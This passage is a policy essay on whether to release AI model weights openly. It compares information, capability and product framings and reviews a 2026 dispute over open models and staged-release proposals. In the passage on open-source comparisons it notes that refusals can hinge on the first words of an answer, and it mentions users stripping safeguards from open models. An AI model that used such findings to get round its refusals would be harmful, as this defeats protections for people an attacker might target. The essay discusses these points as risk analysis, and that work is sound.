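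Finally, the sum counts every successful attack equally, but one attack that shuts down a region's hospitals could be worse than thirty thefts of customer lists. For biological weapons, the average number of attacks hardly matters, because a developer would be trying to prevent even one.

### The three framings side by side

| | Information | Capability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous thing | Facts in the weights that attackers lack | What the model can do when someone runs it | A design that is unsafe in foreseeable use or misuse |
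| Key counterfactual | Could attackers learn the facts elsewhere? | Could attackers run an equally good tool? | Could the developer have supplied something safer? |
| Remedy short of withholding | Filter the facts out of the training data | Give defenders access first, then widen it in stages | Build more durable safeguards, and supply warnings and updates |
| How long withholding helps | Until the facts are public | Until an equivalent open model appears or defences catch up | Until the developer has a safer version |
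| Who bears the burden of proof | Usually whoever wants to keep the facts secret | Disputed: critics are asked for evidence of added risk, developers for test results | The supplier |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose tests show only that the model raises the success rate by 2 to 15 points, which means 6 to 45 extra successful attacks. These tests can't prove whether the number is above or below 10, so the developer publishes the model if critics have to prove that it is above 10, and withholds the model if the developer has to prove that it is below 10.

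Scientists who ask for proof before anyone suppresses a finding can point to the benefits of open research. The people who could be attacked with a published model haven't consented to that risk, which is a good reason to ask its supplier for evidence of safety. Because a delay can be reversed but publication can't, the developer should bear more of the burden of proof as the worst plausible harm increases. For a small model that is weaker than dozens of others, a short comparison with those models should be enough.

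### The open-weights dispute of 2026

In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's models. Other reports suggested that the administration might stop American companies from using Chinese open models.

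On July 24, Nvidia and 24 other organisations published an open letter against restrictions. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft shepherded the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by August 2. OpenAI and Google signed after the first version came out. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

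Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that closed models have dangers too: thieves can steal them, they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and if a whole economy depends on a few of them, one failure affects everyone. It also argues that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the US government does, so defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" that they can adapt and run themselves. It adds that open models let companies control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

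This is mostly the capability framing, with emphasis on what the tool does for defenders and customers. The letter also uses the information framing when it compares open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve. Outsiders can't read weights as they read code, but they can experiment on them. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives examples of what researchers learned this way. One is that refusals in some models depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. Knowing this helps developers build better safeguards, but it also helps people remove existing ones.

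The letter makes a good case against banning open models as a category. It is less helpful to a developer with one unusually dangerous model, because the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and the developer can't withdraw the weights once a harm has appeared. Harm is also hard to demonstrate. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that by October 6, more than a month after Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert took this as evidence against calls to ban open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims seldom learn which model an attacker used.

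### Testing open and closed models alike

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

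Amodei wanted governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, meaning whether the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. He thought the answer to whether open models pose more risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He accepted much of the letter but disputed its claim that broad access helps defenders more. He feared that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years. If he is right, giving defenders the same model as attackers would not be enough to protect people.

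This applies the capability framing consistently. It avoids penalising harmless models for being open or excusing dangerous ones for being closed. But testing both kinds of model doesn't require the same test or pass mark. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them all. Amodei's statement gives no pass mark for either kind, and he acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work and that China would have to take part.

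Someone can want open models to remain legal and still think a developer should hold a particular one back, as two events in August showed. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws, but held back the weights for two weeks of tests, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On August 17 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art, though OpenAI had signed the letter opposing a ban a few weeks earlier.

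### Masnick's criticism

Mike Masnick (2026), founder of the technology site Techdirt, thought that Amodei opposed a ban on open models while asking for measures that would make good ones nearly impossible to build. Amodei had called for both testing and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Masnick argued that a test finds a dangerous ability however the model acquired it, so if testing works, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors.

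That is a strong objection to treating distillation as a misuse problem. But Amodei wanted the crackdown mainly to stop authoritarian governments from catching up with American AI, whether or not their models were open, and a safety test would not prevent that. Masnick could still reply that Amodei had combined an argument about national power with one about public safety, and that people can accept one without accepting the other.

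Masnick also worried that mandatory tests would become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies could afford. Amodei pointed to industry proposals that would exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities. An exemption would help most small developers, but not one that found a cheap way to build a frontier model, the competitor a dominant company has most reason to fear. Publicly funded testing would answer Masnick's objection better.

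Masnick thinks of open models as infrastructure, like Linux. He argues that Americans have usually let new technologies go ahead and dealt with harms as they appeared, and that attempts to approve technologies in advance have tended to work badly. In his view, open software becomes safer because more people find and fix its flaws. This is the capability framing with a presumption in favour of release. It works well when harms are small enough to learn from. The software comparison is weaker, because Amodei was less concerned about flaws in the model than about the harm a working model could do to other people's computers or health, which patching the model would not undo.

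### Private use under authoritarian governments

For some people, hosted access is no substitute for open weights. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a dissident who needs help planning the next day's protest. If she asks a hosted chatbot, her questions go to a company that may have to answer government requests for user data, and an employee or a spy could steal them. She also may not have a bank card the company accepts. If she runs an open model on her own laptop, nobody else sees the plan.

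Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which helps activists use AI. He has seen them build tools for organising protests securely, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet is down. He treats the weights as a capability and values the lack of oversight that worries security analysts. A supplier that can watch criminals can also watch dissidents. A promise of privacy would not fully protect them, because a government may be able to force the company to break it.

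The argument is convincing for models that can write, translate and organise. It does less to justify publishing a model with exceptional hacking or biological skills, which the protest planner does not need. Gladstein acknowledges that models small enough for a phone cannot yet run the personal agents activists want, so activists need open models to improve. A developer could serve them by publishing strong general models with the most dangerous knowledge filtered out. Where dangerous and useful skills are hard to separate, as with hacking, the developer would have to choose between protecting activists and protecting the people an attacker might target.

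### Proposals for release frameworks

Several organisations tried to replace the choice between open and closed with a series of steps. Before the July letter, Özcan and colleagues had proposed tiered release. Thinking Machines published its proposal a week after the letter, having recently released two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The proposal's rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage. Access could begin with a few defenders, widen to monitored public use, and end with release of the weights if the evidence supported it. Before the weights were released, customers could fine-tune a model that stayed on the provider's servers, a service that Thinking Machines sells.

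Thinking Machines drew on all three framings when it tested its Inkling models. It tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, and separately their ability to use that knowledge. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests, to see what would happen if users removed the refusals. Four outside organisations looked for other problems, including harm to vulnerable users such as people at risk of suicide. The company published the models after concluding that they added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. It admitted that it had not yet worked out what evidence should decide whether a model moves to the next stage.

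Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers may publish a model in the green zone if the risk stays acceptable even after other people modify it. Tse and colleagues recommend restricted or staged release for the yellow zone and suspending release for the red zone. A model's zone depends partly on how well society can cope, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be publishable later without any change to its weights. The invented model would probably be yellow, and the developer could spend the six months giving hospitals and software makers early access.

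Another proposal is for governments to pay for safer products. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make developing safer open models a national priority, because otherwise the world will build on Chinese ones. This is close to the product framing, since the remedy for an unsafe product is a better one. Better American models would help a school that wants a reliable open model, but they would not reduce the danger from GLM-5.3, because an attacker can choose the least safe model available.

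### Using one framing or several

Using only one framing has practical advantages. A court or export office has to put weights in some legal category, a small developer may be able to afford only one kind of test, and outsiders can check a simple rule more easily. An analyst who uses all three framings also has to decide what to do when they give different results. If a finding of hazard under any one framing is enough to block a release, more harmless models will be blocked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the analysis under each framing wrongly flags 20% of harmless models and that the errors are independent. Using all three would then block 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of harmless models. If approval under any one framing were enough for release, more harmful models would be released.

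The better method is to use all three to find the relevant facts and then make one estimate. Suppose tests of the invented model show that half of its 10 points come from facts and half from work it does for the attacker. The 90% of attackers who know the facts gain 5 points and the rest gain 10, for an average of

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 points.

Over 300 attempts, that is 16.5 extra successful attacks. If the safeguards hold in 60% of attempts, 6.6 remain, which is within the developer's limit of 10, so it can publish. If someone removes the safeguards in the first week, the number returns to nearly 16.5 and the developer should have waited. The decision therefore depends on how long the safeguards last, which the developer can investigate before publishing. Even when the estimated added risk is small, a supplier may still owe its users warnings and updates.

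Using only one framing also lets a developer choose the one that gives the answer it wants. Without falsifying anything, a developer that wants to publish can report the 3 attacks from the information framing, and one that wants to protect its hosted service can report the 30 from the capability framing. The parties to the 2026 dispute had similar incentives. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Companies that sell such access gain when governments scrutinise open models. These interests don't show that anyone's argument is wrong, and OpenAI and Google signed the letter despite selling closed models.

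A developer can limit its own discretion by settling its assumptions before it sees the results. Zhang recommends that developers specify in advance which attackers they worry about, much as medical researchers register trial plans. Developers could also record which existing models they will compare theirs with, how much added harm they would accept, and how they will test whether the safeguards last. If the developer of the invented model had written down its limit of 10 attacks and later raised it to 35, outsiders could ask what it had learned in between.
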